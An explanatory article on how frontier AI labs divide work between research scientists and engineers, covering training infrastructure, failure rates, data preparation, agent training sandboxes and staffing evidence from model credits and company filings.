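# The shift from research scientists to engineers in frontier AI lab staffing

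## What do research scientists and engineers do at an AI lab?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best available level. Research scientists and research engineers have traditionally dominated their technical staff. Research scientists are hired mainly to originate and test ideas, and they usually have a doctorate and publications. Research engineers build and run the code, experiments and training systems that the research needs. In the 2010s, scientists had higher standing than engineers. Models have since grown so large that training one can occupy many thousands of specialised chips, and a good deal of the work now goes into keeping those chips running and supplying them with data. People in the field therefore speak of a shift from scientists to engineers, though they do not always mean the same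 thing by it.

### How a lab makes a model

The work falls into seven rough stages, and people move back and forth between them more than a list suggests.

Research at an AI lab starts with an idea for making models better, such as a change to the network's design or a new way of choosing training data. Labs have traditionally hired scientists to come up with these ideas. In its *Research Scientist* job posting, OpenAI looks for candidates with a record of new ideas in machine learning, such as first-author papers, and expects them to advance a team's research agenda. Google DeepMind likewise wants its scientists to define the key research questions and design experiments to answer them.

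Many ideas fail, so the lab tries them on a small model first. Somebody writes the code, trains one version with the change and one without, and compares the results. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* lists among its sample projects comparing the computing efficiency of different versions of the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. Traditionally, a scientist designed such a test and an engineer set it up and ran it, although many scientists wrote their own prototypes.

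Language models learn from text, which somebody has to collect. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Data Ingestion* role, the main task is to build and maintain a web crawler, a program that moves from page to page copying what it finds. The engineer also builds the pipelines that process this material and runs experiments on its quality. Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, a position paper based largely on public job descriptions, lists data pipelines among the things research scientists often delegate.

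Pretraining is the stage when the model learns to predict the text in that collection. This happens in a training run, a single continuous process in which a cluster of chips adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior). Engineers do most of the work to keep the run going. According to Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, they trace faults that may lie in the hardware, the network between machines or the training process itself. They are on call when the company launches a model, sometimes on evenings and weekends. In Piskala's scheme, scientists need only the basics of training across many machines.

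A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so using examples, human judgments and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters according to how well its attempts at a task score. In an interview, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), OpenAI engineer Daniel Ziegler described an earlier, related method. People watched pairs of clips of a simulated one-legged robot and picked the better attempt at a back flip. A few hundred choices were enough to train the robot, whereas a formula for scoring back flips had proved hard to write. Traditionally, scientists designed methods like this and engineers implemented them. OpenAI now advertises post-training work under both titles, in a job posting called *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training*.

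Evaluation means finding out what the model can do, which is often hard. While at OpenAI, Olsson worked on the evaluation system for a program that learned the computer game Dota 2 by playing against itself. A player is evenly matched with its own copy, so the results of these games didn't measure progress. The team therefore saved old versions of the program, played them against newer ones and ranked them all. Piskala assigns the design and analysis of experiments mainly to scientists, while research engineers often build the software for evaluating models.

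The last kind of work is serving, which means running the finished model for its users. Engineers at Anthropic route each request to a suitable machine and manage the load across several makes of chip. They do this for the company's own scientists as well as its customers. Scientists play at most a supporting role in this work.

### The five jobs

Job postings fit the two basic definitions fairly well, with some overlap. Google DeepMind's posting for *Research Scientist, Gemini Personal Intelligence* lists a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a record of publications or major industry contributions, and strong software engineering skills. The title is also used well outside computing. Google DeepMind has advertised for a research scientist in philosophy and human values to study ethics and the effects of advanced AI.

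A research engineer on Google DeepMind's education work builds experiments and systems for testing hypotheses quickly, owns the infrastructure for long-term research, and works with scientists to turn their research into robust experiments. In *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, Huyen says that, loosely, scientists come up with original ideas and engineers set up and run the experiments for them. But she adds that on some teams both groups do both, and she attributes the separate titles mainly to bureaucracy.

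The clearest example of how broad a research engineer's duties can be comes from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle that releases its models openly. Ai2's *Senior Research Engineer, Olmo + Molmo*, named after two of its model families, describes a single job that includes preparing data, building training systems, training and evaluating models, and helping to release them. The engineer also scopes and leads research projects, which is traditionally defined as a scientist's job.

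A machine learning engineer works closer to the product. In Piskala's typical case, a scientist develops a model in a notebook, an interactive document for trying out code. The engineer then rewrites it as dependable software, connects it to live data and makes it fast enough for customers. The job title is more common outside core research labs, and some companies use it interchangeably with research engineer.

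Infrastructure engineering is work on the clusters, networks and software that let thousands of chips train or serve a model together. A senior example is Anthropic's *Staff Software Engineer, Node Infra*, who brings new machines into service in clusters of thousands to hundreds of thousands of machines and builds systems that automatically detect, isolate and repair faulty hardware. Every large experiment depends on this work, although the duties don't include proposing ideas about machine learning.

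Data engineering is harder to match to one job title. In the ordinary software industry, a data engineer builds systems that move and transform a company's records. Frontier labs need that too, and Anthropic's *Senior Software Engineer, Infrastructure* job includes designing data pipelines with standard industry tools. At a lab, the term also covers collecting, filtering, generating and mixing training data, and building practice environments for reinforcement learning. People with quite different titles do this work. Anthropic's crawler job, for example, is titled research engineer and has the same advertised salary as the infrastructure job, $320,000 to $405,000.

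### The older division

From about 2014 to 2019, three corporate labs set much of the pattern for these roles: DeepMind in London, Google's own deep learning group, Google Brain, and Facebook AI Research (FAIR). DeepMind separated scientists from engineers most formally, with different hiring routes, career ladders and expectations. In *Applying for technical roles*, an undated account, DeepMind employees Behbahani, Parkyn and Rosca write that most research scientists were hired after finishing a doctorate. Candidates for that job took a technical quiz and a coding interview, then gave a talk on their own research and discussed it with a series of researchers. The lab considered research engineers to be part researcher and part engineer. It recruited software engineers separately from both groups, to build tools that would speed up research.

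According to Huyen, research scientists were often better paid than engineers and had more academic standing. She mentions a candidate who chose a startup over a large technology company because only the startup would give him the title of research scientist.

At Facebook, the clearest division between research and engineering was by department. Jerome Pesenti, who headed the company's AI work, said in the interview *Facebook as an AI company* that most of its AI research took place in his organisation, which included FAIR and an applied research team, while most of its machine learning engineers worked outside it in product teams. This does not show how scientists and engineers shared the work within FAIR.

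In the 2018 interview with Ziegler and Olsson, Ziegler described his work as the first research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. He had left a doctorate at Stanford and spent six weeks preparing for OpenAI's job interview, largely by reimplementing published algorithms. He took over implementation from two research scientists, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, which left them more time to think about the concepts behind their methods. He worked about ten hours a day, writing machine learning code, launching batches of experiments with different settings, and fixing bugs. He often kept a second project going while the first one's experiments ran.

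Ziegler guessed that perhaps 75% of what a machine learning researcher does is exactly what an engineer does: implementing models, running experiments, tuning them and fixing what breaks. The scientist also brought close knowledge of the literature and new ideas about where to go next. Ziegler chose many of the day-to-day experiments himself and thought he could move into setting direction if he wanted to.

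Olsson had a similar experience at Google Brain, where her title was research software engineer. Nobody restricted what she could work on, and she had spent part of the year on a project she devised herself. She did not yet think she was strong at choosing a research direction and leading it alone, and she treated the title as a rough label for the skills a person has when they join. She spent about a fifth of her time on policy and outreach, which fall outside the usual division between research and engineering.

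The DeepMind account also suggests that the roles overlapped, though two engineers at two labs are a small sample and OpenAI was already looser about titles than DeepMind. Feryal Behbahani, a research scientist at DeepMind, listed coding among her regular activities, along with thinking about projects, reading papers and discussing ideas. Her colleague Mihaela Rosca, a research engineer, was emphatic that engineers could lead projects and gave AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, as one example. The older division between scientists and engineers did exist in hiring, rank and pay, but it seems to have been much weaker in daily work. Contrasting scientists who once only thought with engineers who now build would therefore exaggerate how much has changed.

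### Titles, tasks and hours

A claim that labs have shifted toward engineers can mean any of three things.

The shift can mean a change in job titles, with engineers making up a larger share of staff. This version is the easiest to check, because job postings and professional profiles are public, but also the easiest to distort, because a company can change titles quickly. Several labs now call both scientists and engineers "member of technical staff", and official statistics use their own definition of a researcher, regardless of job title.

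The shift toward engineers can be a change in tasks, with people doing more engineering than their predecessors did under the same title. Job postings offer some evidence of this, but they describe the employee a company hopes to find. Piskala concedes that his sources can be aspirational. Postings can also be inconsistent. For example, OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* advertises for an engineer and then describes the role as that of "a researcher".

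The shift can also be in hours, with engineering taking up a larger share of the time people at the lab spend working. This meaning comes closest to the question of what labor a model requires, but it has the weakest evidence. For its pretraining job, Anthropic wants someone whose ideal split between research and engineering is "roughly 50/50", which describes the applicant's preference, not how anyone actually spends their time. Ziegler's 75% is one man's estimate of how much two jobs overlapped.

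A research scientist who spends thirty-five hours of a fifty-hour week finding out why a training job keeps crashing would count as a scientist by title, as both a scientist and an engineer by task, and as mostly an engineer by hours, since engineering took up 70% of the week. Such people exist, though no one has published records of their hours. Piskala cites a newly hired research scientist at Meta who went through what was essentially a standard software engineering interview for a job that consisted mainly of writing backend software and internal tools.

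## Why does training large models take so much engineering?

A large model does not fit on one chip, and one chip could not finish training it in anyone's lifetime. The largest version of Llama 3, whose training Meta described in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, while each of Meta's graphics processors (GPUs) had 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also needs memory for the optimizer, the part of the program that decides how much to change each parameter and keeps running records for all of them. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, put the memory for a common optimizer at six times that of the parameters. Together, the parameters and optimizer need nearly 5,700 gigabytes, the full memory of about 70 GPUs, and the intermediate results need more.

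Training a large model in a reasonable time takes far more chips than fitting it in memory does. Meta planned to use 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model, and each chip performed roughly 400 trillion per second in the main part of the run. At that rate, one chip would have needed about 3,000 years. With 16,384 chips, the arithmetic takes a little over two months, provided that they all keep working and seldom wait for one another. Meeting those two conditions takes a great deal of engineering.

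### Splitting the work

Engineers combine several ways of dividing a training run. In data parallelism, the cluster holds many copies of the model, each training on different text. After every step, the copies pool their gradients, the calculated adjustments for each parameter, so they all make the same update and stay identical.

Tensor parallelism splits a single layer across several chips. A layer mostly multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers, so eight chips can each hold an eighth of the grid and compute an eighth of the answer. The chips have to combine their parts before the next layer can begin, and they do this many times in one training step. Meta therefore kept each group of eight inside one server, where the links between chips are fastest.

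Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers among groups of chips, with each group passing its results to the group that holds the next layers. The later groups idle until work reaches them, and the early ones idle at the end. Engineers reduce this idle time by feeding the text through in small pieces and by giving each group several thin slices of the model instead of one thick one. With P groups, V slices per group and M pieces of text, the ratio of idle time to working time is (P − 1) / (V × M). For example, 16 groups processing 16 pieces of text would idle for 15 minutes for every 16 they worked if each group had one slice, but for less than two minutes if each had eight.

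In the main stage of training Llama 3, Meta split each layer 8 ways and the depth of the model 16 ways, and ran 128 copies, using 16,384 chips in total (8 × 16 × 128). For the final stage, on much longer documents, it added context parallelism, which divides the text itself among chips, and had to rearrange the whole layout. Meta even changed the model's design to suit the layout, removing one layer from each of the first and last pipeline groups because they had extra work to process.

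Because the work is divided among many chips, a training step cannot finish until the slowest chip finishes its share. Meta found that one chip that was slow but still working could hold up thousands of others. Midday heat alone changed the speed of Meta's training run by 1 to 2%. When every chip paused at once, for example to save progress, the data center's power draw could swing by tens of megawatts.

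Larger clusters spread over several buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a Meta network in which messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. The system keeps each copy of the model inside one building. Only the traffic for pooling gradients, which tolerates delay best, crosses between buildings.

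### How often a run fails

In ordinary synchronous training, a single chip failure stops the whole run, which then restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3's pretraining, 47 of them planned, mostly for maintenance, and 419 unexpected. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Wan and colleagues cite Meta as reporting a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure matches the average time between all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones and those caused by software bugs.

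Meta's 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips came to about 21.2 million chip-hours, with 419 unexpected interruptions. That is about one interruption per 50,700 chip-hours, though the true number may be a little lower if Meta sometimes used fewer chips. At that rate, a single chip would run for nearly six years between failures, but the full cluster stopped about every three hours, and a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

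Meta's later experience was worse than that projection. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips, or one per 30,000 chip-hours, though they call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. Yet on a recurring run with about 32,000 chips, Meta saw only 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day, or one per 83,000 chip-hours if each server held eight chips as before. The rate per chip evidently depends on the hardware and software in use, so simple scaling gives only a rough guide. The causes change as well. In the 32,000-chip run, faulty GPU computation had gone from the most common cause to the fourth after Meta's engineers worked on it, and memory faults had become the most common. Another growing group of failures came from a bug in the software built into storage drives.

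Each failure also wastes more time as the number of chips grows. Restarting 100,000 chips took Meta up to 10 minutes. Reconnecting them took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart could take several minutes, instead of the usual 20 seconds. If a run fails every 18 minutes and restarting takes 10 of those minutes, only the other 8, or 44%, are useful.

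### Training through failures

Recent runs avoid stopping every machine when one fails. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 of its own TPU chips, spread across more than one data center. Hardware failures interrupted the run multiple times an hour, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Under the old method, healthy machines waited 10 minutes or more after each interruption, so three interruptions an hour would have wasted at least half the run. Google's system instead drops the affected slice of chips and continues with the rest at about 97% of full speed. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, and the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing.

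Google engineers call the rate of useful progress "goodput". A system that spends a tenth of its time recovering from errors has a goodput of 90%. *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first generation of Gemini models, gives 97% for Google's largest training job, up from 85%. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives 93% for Gemini 2.5 and notes that the earlier 97% was at a smaller scale. Better recovery had not quite made up for the increase in scale.

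Meta's method for training on 100,000 chips, described by Salpekar and colleagues, divides the cluster into replicas of thousands of chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its replica restarts while the others continue training. The restarted replica fetches the current state from healthy chips and contributes a gradient of zero to its first exchange, after which all copies match again. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, and the team estimates that useful training time rose from 44% to 80%.

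A run with a missing replica learns from less text in that step. The team had to find out whether this harms the model, which is a question about learning rather than networks. They found no significant effect on final quality, but they tested it on 256 chips and extrapolated.

### The daily labor

In 2022 Meta published the logbook of an earlier model, OPT-175B, which it had trained on 992 chips. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, counts over 40 interruptions in two weeks of that logbook, or roughly one every eight hours. That is about six times as many per chip-hour as Llama 3 later had. According to the survey, 56% of the total time was lost to failures. After each interruption, engineers have to find the fault, remove the bad machine and resume from a checkpoint, whatever the hour.

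Smaller teams still restart interrupted training runs by hand. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center began training Salamandra, a family of open models, on a new cluster before it opened to other users. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), someone had to submit a new job every time an error interrupted the run. Once other users arrived, each new job also had to wait in a queue until enough machines were free.

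By the time of Llama 3, Meta had automated nearly all recovery from training interruptions. Only three of the 419 unexpected interruptions needed significant manual work. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of the labor in a run. People now work mostly on building and maintaining the automation, and on the faults it cannot handle.

The worst of those faults is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. In Meta's 32,000-chip run, such numerical trouble caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but individual investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million, and the team worked backward from their position in the model to the server that held them. Google has automated part of this search with a system that repeats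 any step with suspicious results and compares the two outcomes chip by chip. Google repeated about 0.25% of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run for this reason, and 6% of the repeats revealed hardware corruption.

Engineers also stop runs on purpose. Over three months at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, Wan and colleagues logged some 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs, most of them presumably small. Of these incidents, 9,582, or 17%, were manual restarts to change a job's code or data. Such changes can introduce new faults. Among ByteDance's largest jobs in one month, 41 of 62 crashes from illegal memory access came from users' code and the rest from the infrastructure. The company's system can therefore roll the code back to an earlier version, and it holds some changes until the next failure stops the run anyway. On one three-month job with 9,600 chips, it kept training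 productive 97% of the time.

These records show that training a model of this size requires a lot of engineering, but not that engineering takes more labor than research. The records include chip-hours and interruptions but not staff hours, and infrastructure teams wrote several of them about their own work.

### Getting more out of each chip

Even a healthy chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Hardware utilization here means the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Llama 3's training reached 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% on 16,384 with long documents. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 chips, cites a median utilization of 52% for Microsoft's clusters, but that figure measures how busy the chips were, and a chip can be busy while running well below its top speed.

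Meta's three percentages come from three different layouts, not from improvement over time. A chip at 43% does 1.13 times the work of a chip at 38%. The arithmetic planned for Llama 3 would take about 27.8 million chip-hours at 38% and 24.5 million at 43%. The difference, about 3.2 million, is more than the 2.788 million chip-hours the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the full training of its V3 model, on a slightly different chip. Raising 100,000 chips from 38% to 43% would add as much capacity as about 13,000 more chips.

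Engineers have to do much of their tuning after a training run has started, because the layouts that work best in small tests are often not the best at full scale. Wan and colleagues followed a 1,000-chip job at ByteDance for ten days, during which it ran in 28 separate stretches. Utilization climbed as engineers adjusted how work was divided among the chips and merged small operations into larger ones. After a manual restart, they sometimes moved the training back a few steps to check that the new code reproduced the old loss (the model's prediction error) bit for bit.

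### Preparing the data

Data engineering starts with raw web pages. For Llama 3, Meta wrote its own program to extract the text from each page, with special handling for mathematics and code. Meta then removed duplicates in three passes. The first kept only the latest version of the page at each web address, the second removed nearly identical documents, and the third deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a set of 30 million documents. Meta's staff read samples and saw that the third pass also removed some good text that appeared often, but models trained on the result did clearly better.

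Filtering removes the remaining junk. Simple rules catch pages full of repeated log messages or adult content. To filter for quality, Meta used its previous model, Llama 2, to label whether each document in a set met written requirements. It then trained a much smaller model on those labels to score the whole collection with less computation.

The mix of data sources also matters. Meta settled on roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. To choose this mix, the team trained small models on candidate mixes, used the results to predict how a large model would perform, and then tested the best candidate at a larger size. To judge a small new dataset, they took a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters and finished training it on a blend that was 30% new material. This work requires building pipelines, but the choices are based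 on experiments, so it would be arbitrary to classify all of it as engineering.

Synthetic data is training material produced by a model. In Llama 3's post-training, the model wrote answers to a prompt, a second model scored them, and Meta trained on the ones that scored well. DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability from its R1 model to V3. DeepSeek also removes mass-generated text from its web data because models trained on too much of it can deteriorate, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on V3's successor. So labs filter out machine-written text from the web while producing their own under controlled conditions. V4's training data contained more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 14.8 trillion for V3.

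### Building places to practice

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps. Training them with reinforcement learning requires practice environments as well as text. Each environment contains a codebase, the software it depends on, a task, and tests that score the result. The agent may install programs and change files, so each attempt needs its own isolated machine, called a sandbox. Building these environments and running them in bulk became a large job in 2025 and 2026.

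*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that DeepSeek uses to run sandboxes for training agents. One unit of about 160 servers starts around 3 million sandboxes a day and has held more than 380,000 at once. A single training job may request up to 32,000 together. The sandboxes range from a short script to a complete Android phone, and many tasks need a combination of software that no other task uses. Fetching all the software in advance made jobs take 1.7 times as long in DeepSeek's test, so the system loads each file only when the agent opens it.

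Interruptions also complicate agent training. DeepSeek regularly moves GPUs from one training job to another, and for a long time this also ended the program guiding the agent through its task. Engineers had to reconstruct the lost attempt from a log of commands. Since V4.1, that program has run outside the GPU cluster, and the sandboxes pause when the job loses its GPUs and resume when it gets them back.

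Huang and colleagues consider it impractical to build so many environments by hand. At DeepSeek, AI agents now assemble them under rules written by staff, and researchers have built a platform to check their quality. The agents work under separate accounts, and the system deletes their leftover files because the model would learn nothing from an environment that still contained the answer.

American labs have also been hiring people to work on the same problem. In March 2026, according to *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), Anthropic was hiring for one team that builds environments and manages outside suppliers, and for another that makes long and highly realistic environments. OpenAI was looking for researchers to develop training with simulators, self-play and synthetic feedback.

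### When systems work is research

DeepSeek-V3 shows why the line between engineering and research is hard to draw. The model is a mixture of experts, a network with many specialized parts that sends each token to only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The experts are on different servers, so tokens constantly travel between machines. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

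DeepSeek's engineers used a schedule called DualPipe to overlap communication with computation. It feeds pieces of text into the pipeline from both ends, so that a chip can compute on one piece while the data for another is in transit. When communication and computation take equal time, overlapping them can at most double the speed, and DeepSeek overlapped nearly all of the communication. The network also affected the model's design. Links within a server were about three times as fast as links between servers, so DeepSeek sent each token to experts on at most four servers. This restricted the choice of experts, which is part of how the model learns.

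*DeepSeek-V4* turns this into a general rule. Let C be a chip's computing speed and B the speed of its connection. Communication can disappear entirely behind computation as long as

C / B ≤ (operations needed) / (bytes sent).

For the larger V4 model, the rule's threshold is 6,144 operations per byte, so a connection of one gigabyte per second is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. A faster connection adds little benefit. DeepSeek offers the rule to chip makers as design advice.

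V3's other advance was to do most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This saves memory and in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, so when many values share a scale, a single very large one can cause the small ones to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of values its own scale, using groups of 128 for the signals passing through the network. The chips also kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products, which led to errors of up to nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 terms. To reduce these errors, the engineers moved the running total into a more precise format after every 128 terms. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision throughout.

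Nobody could tell from the code alone whether a model would learn properly with 8-bit training, so DeepSeek first tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters (*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). The loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit version, a difference the company judged to be within the ordinary randomness of training. It then trained V3 itself in 8 bits and never had to roll the run back. The direct comparison covers only the smaller models, but DeepSeek was the first to show that the method works at V3's size. This work on number formats and chip instructions tested a hypothesis by experiment and produced a new result.

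While DeepSeek was training V4, the loss kept jumping, and returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only until the next jump. Its staff traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the choice of experts seemed to make worse. Training became stable when the model chose its experts with slightly outdated parameters. This method takes about 20% more time, so they also built a detector that switches it on only after a jump. They admit that they don't fully understand why the method works, and it would be hard to say whether finding it was engineering or science.

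The best-known figure about DeepSeek-V3 is DeepSeek's estimate that training cost $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The estimate covers only the official training and excludes earlier research, trial experiments and wages, so it can't be used to determine how much research and how much engineering the model required.

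## How are frontier labs' staff divided between research and engineering?

No frontier lab publishes a count of its scientists and engineers. The nearest substitutes are the credits some labs publish with new models, filings for public share offerings, and job postings. OpenAI's credits for a large 2025 model name slightly more people in infrastructure than in research. But in March 2026, research made up only 12% of job openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Both results can be right, because credits cover past work on one model, while openings are unfilled jobs across the company.

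### Credits for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) ends with a list of contributors, grouped by what they worked on. GPT-4 itself is long out of date, but the list is still useful because it is much more detailed than OpenAI's credits for GPT-4.5 two years later. The pretraining part has six headings:

| Heading | People |
|---|---|
| Data | 36 |
| Training run babysitting | 24 |
| Optimization and architecture | 15 |
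| Distributed training infrastructure | 14 |
| Compute cluster scaling | 10 |
| Hardware correctness | 8 |

These add up to 107 places, but 22 people appear more than once, so 68 different people fill them. "Babysitting" means watching the run and dealing with whatever goes wrong. Optimization and architecture covers the design of the network and the method for adjusting its parameters, and is closest to a scientist's traditional work.

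The number of engineers among the 68 depends almost entirely on who counts as one. Nineteen people, or 28%, are listed under at least one of the three infrastructure headings (training infrastructure, cluster scaling and hardware correctness) and under neither data nor optimization and architecture. They would be engineers on almost any definition. Only eight people worked on optimization and architecture and nothing else in pretraining. If everyone except those eight is an engineer, the share is 88%. The remaining 41 people count as engineers only under this broader definition. Of these, 27 worked only on data, which at Meta involved both building pipelines and running experiments, and most of the other 14 combined two or more kinds of work.

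OpenAI also names 18 core contributors to GPT-4's pretraining and gives each a role. Ten of the roles, more than half, concern infrastructure, including throughput, uptime, networking and the correctness of the hardware. Three concern optimization, two data, and two both architecture and data. The last, "execution lead", is ambiguous. Some contributors also worked outside their main area. Jakub Pachocki, who led both the whole effort and its optimization work, is also listed under training infrastructure and "babysitting". Seven of the 15 people in optimization and architecture took part in the babysitting.

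The overlap between research and engineering is clearest in the team that taught GPT-4 to interpret images. OpenAI calls Hyeonwoo Noh the team's research lead and Raul Puri its engineering lead, but credits both with work on architecture research, distributed training infrastructure and monitoring training runs ("babysitting").

The balance was different in other parts of the project. Seven people researched long context, the ability to handle long documents, and only one worked on its kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. In post-training, 39 people contributed to datasets and 25 to data infrastructure, with 13 doing both. The core contributors to post-training included two product managers and an operations manager for human data, whose roles were neither research nor engineering. OpenAI credits 21 people with evaluating the model's capabilities, six of whom also worked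 on pretraining. For image input, seven people handled both deployment and post-training.

GPT-4's credits don't show how long each person worked on the model. For example, if each of the 14 people in training infrastructure had spent 50 weeks on it and each of the 36 people in data had spent five, infrastructure would have taken 700 weeks of work and data 180, although data has more than twice as many names. OpenAI has not published the real figures. Lists of this kind also leave out work on ideas that failed or went into another model. This probably hides more research than engineering, since many ideas fail and the machines have to be kept running whether or not they do.

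OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, the month before the report came out, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. The 68 people in pretraining would be 18% of that number, but they did the work earlier, when the company was presumably smaller, and some may have left by February.

### Credits for GPT-4.5

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it called the model its largest so far. The credits in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) come to 364 names, each of which appears once:

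| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 127 | 35% |
| Scaling | 87 | 24% |
| Research | 76 | 21% |
| Safety systems | 33 | 9% |
| Foundational contributors | 22 | 6% |
| Executive leadership | 19 | 5% |

OpenAI does not define "scaling", but it appears to be mainly infrastructure engineering, since nine of the 25 people listed under GPT-4's three infrastructure headings are in this group. If scaling counts as engineering and research as science, engineers made up 53% of the two groups combined. Core contributors were split almost evenly, with 32 in scaling and 31 in research.

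This result depends on how each group is classified. If safety staff count as researchers, the engineering share drops to 44%. If safety staff are left out and all 127 people in deployment count as engineers, it rises to 74%, although some of the deployment staff probably worked on the product, legal questions or communications. The 22 foundational contributors are the hardest to classify. They include Amin Tootoonchian, who had led systems and networking for GPT-4, and Alex Paino, who had been deputy lead for its architecture and data.

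The two lists are weak evidence of a trend because their groups have different boundaries. GPT-4's list has 25 people under infrastructure and 15 under optimization and architecture, while GPT-4.5's has 87 under scaling and 76 under research. GPT-4.5's list has no heading for data or post-training, and most of the people who did that work are presumably under research. The apparently faster growth in research could easily come from relabeling.

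Following individuals from one list to the other avoids some of this problem. Of the 25 people in infrastructure for GPT-4, nine went on to scaling, four to research, two to the foundational group and two to executive leadership. The other eight do not appear, either because they had left or were working on something else. One of the four in research, Mikhail Pavlov, had been in charge of software correctness for GPT-4. Another, Eric Sigler, was credited in GPT-4's pretraining only for scaling the cluster. Of the 15 people in optimization and architecture, four went to research and none to scaling. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the earlier accounts by engineers who could move toward research if they wanted to.

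OpenAI staff later discussed the model in a recorded conversation, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. According to an excerpt in *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, Tootoonchian said that the software used for GPT-4 could not have trained the new model without changes to the software. No single cluster had enough chips, so the team had to train across several, and it had to combine many streams of work in a short time. This helps explain why scaling needed so many people. However, Tootoonchian was OpenAI's chief system architect, and a colleague in research might have given a different account. OpenAI's announcement attributes the model to more computing power and data, and to new work on architecture and optimization.

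The list also presumably leaves out the Microsoft engineers who built and maintained the data centers where OpenAI trained GPT-4.5. Including them would raise the share of engineering.

### What company filings count

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before offering shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that the company had about 5,300 employees on September 30, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Both figures cover all staff, including scientists, salespeople and lawyers.

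Filings often separate staff in sales or administration from those in research and development, but they normally don't divide research and development further. That category usually includes both the scientists who test ideas and the software engineers who build products, so even a complete table of staff by function would not show how many of each a company employs.

Pay is also a poor guide to the split between researchers and engineers. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month. That monthly figure matches a headcount of 5,300, which was the total at the end of a quarter of fast growth, so the average headcount was probably lower and the average cost somewhat higher. The figure is also a mean across every job, so it doesn't separate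 researchers from engineers. Stock makes it harder still to interpret. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's spending on stock compensation rose by $1.9 billion and its spending on cash pay by $510 million. Stock therefore made up 79% of the combined increase, and its recorded cost depends on the company's valuation as well as on the number and kind of people it hires.

The filings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), also don't show how staff are divided between research and engineering. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, used the prospectuses for their January 2026 public offerings to sort their spending into broad categories, with all staff in one category. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, or 15% of its expenses, and $142 million on computing for research and development. Z.ai spent $72 million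 on staff in the first half of 2025, or 23% of its expenses, and $183 million on computing for research and development. For every dollar spent on staff, MiniMax spent about three on research computing and Z.ai about two and a half. These ratios may help explain why labs want people who can keep chips in use.

Epoch AI's figure of $2.9 billion for Anthropic's staff costs in 2025 is the company's estimated total expenses minus computing, so it also includes rent, marketing and everything else.

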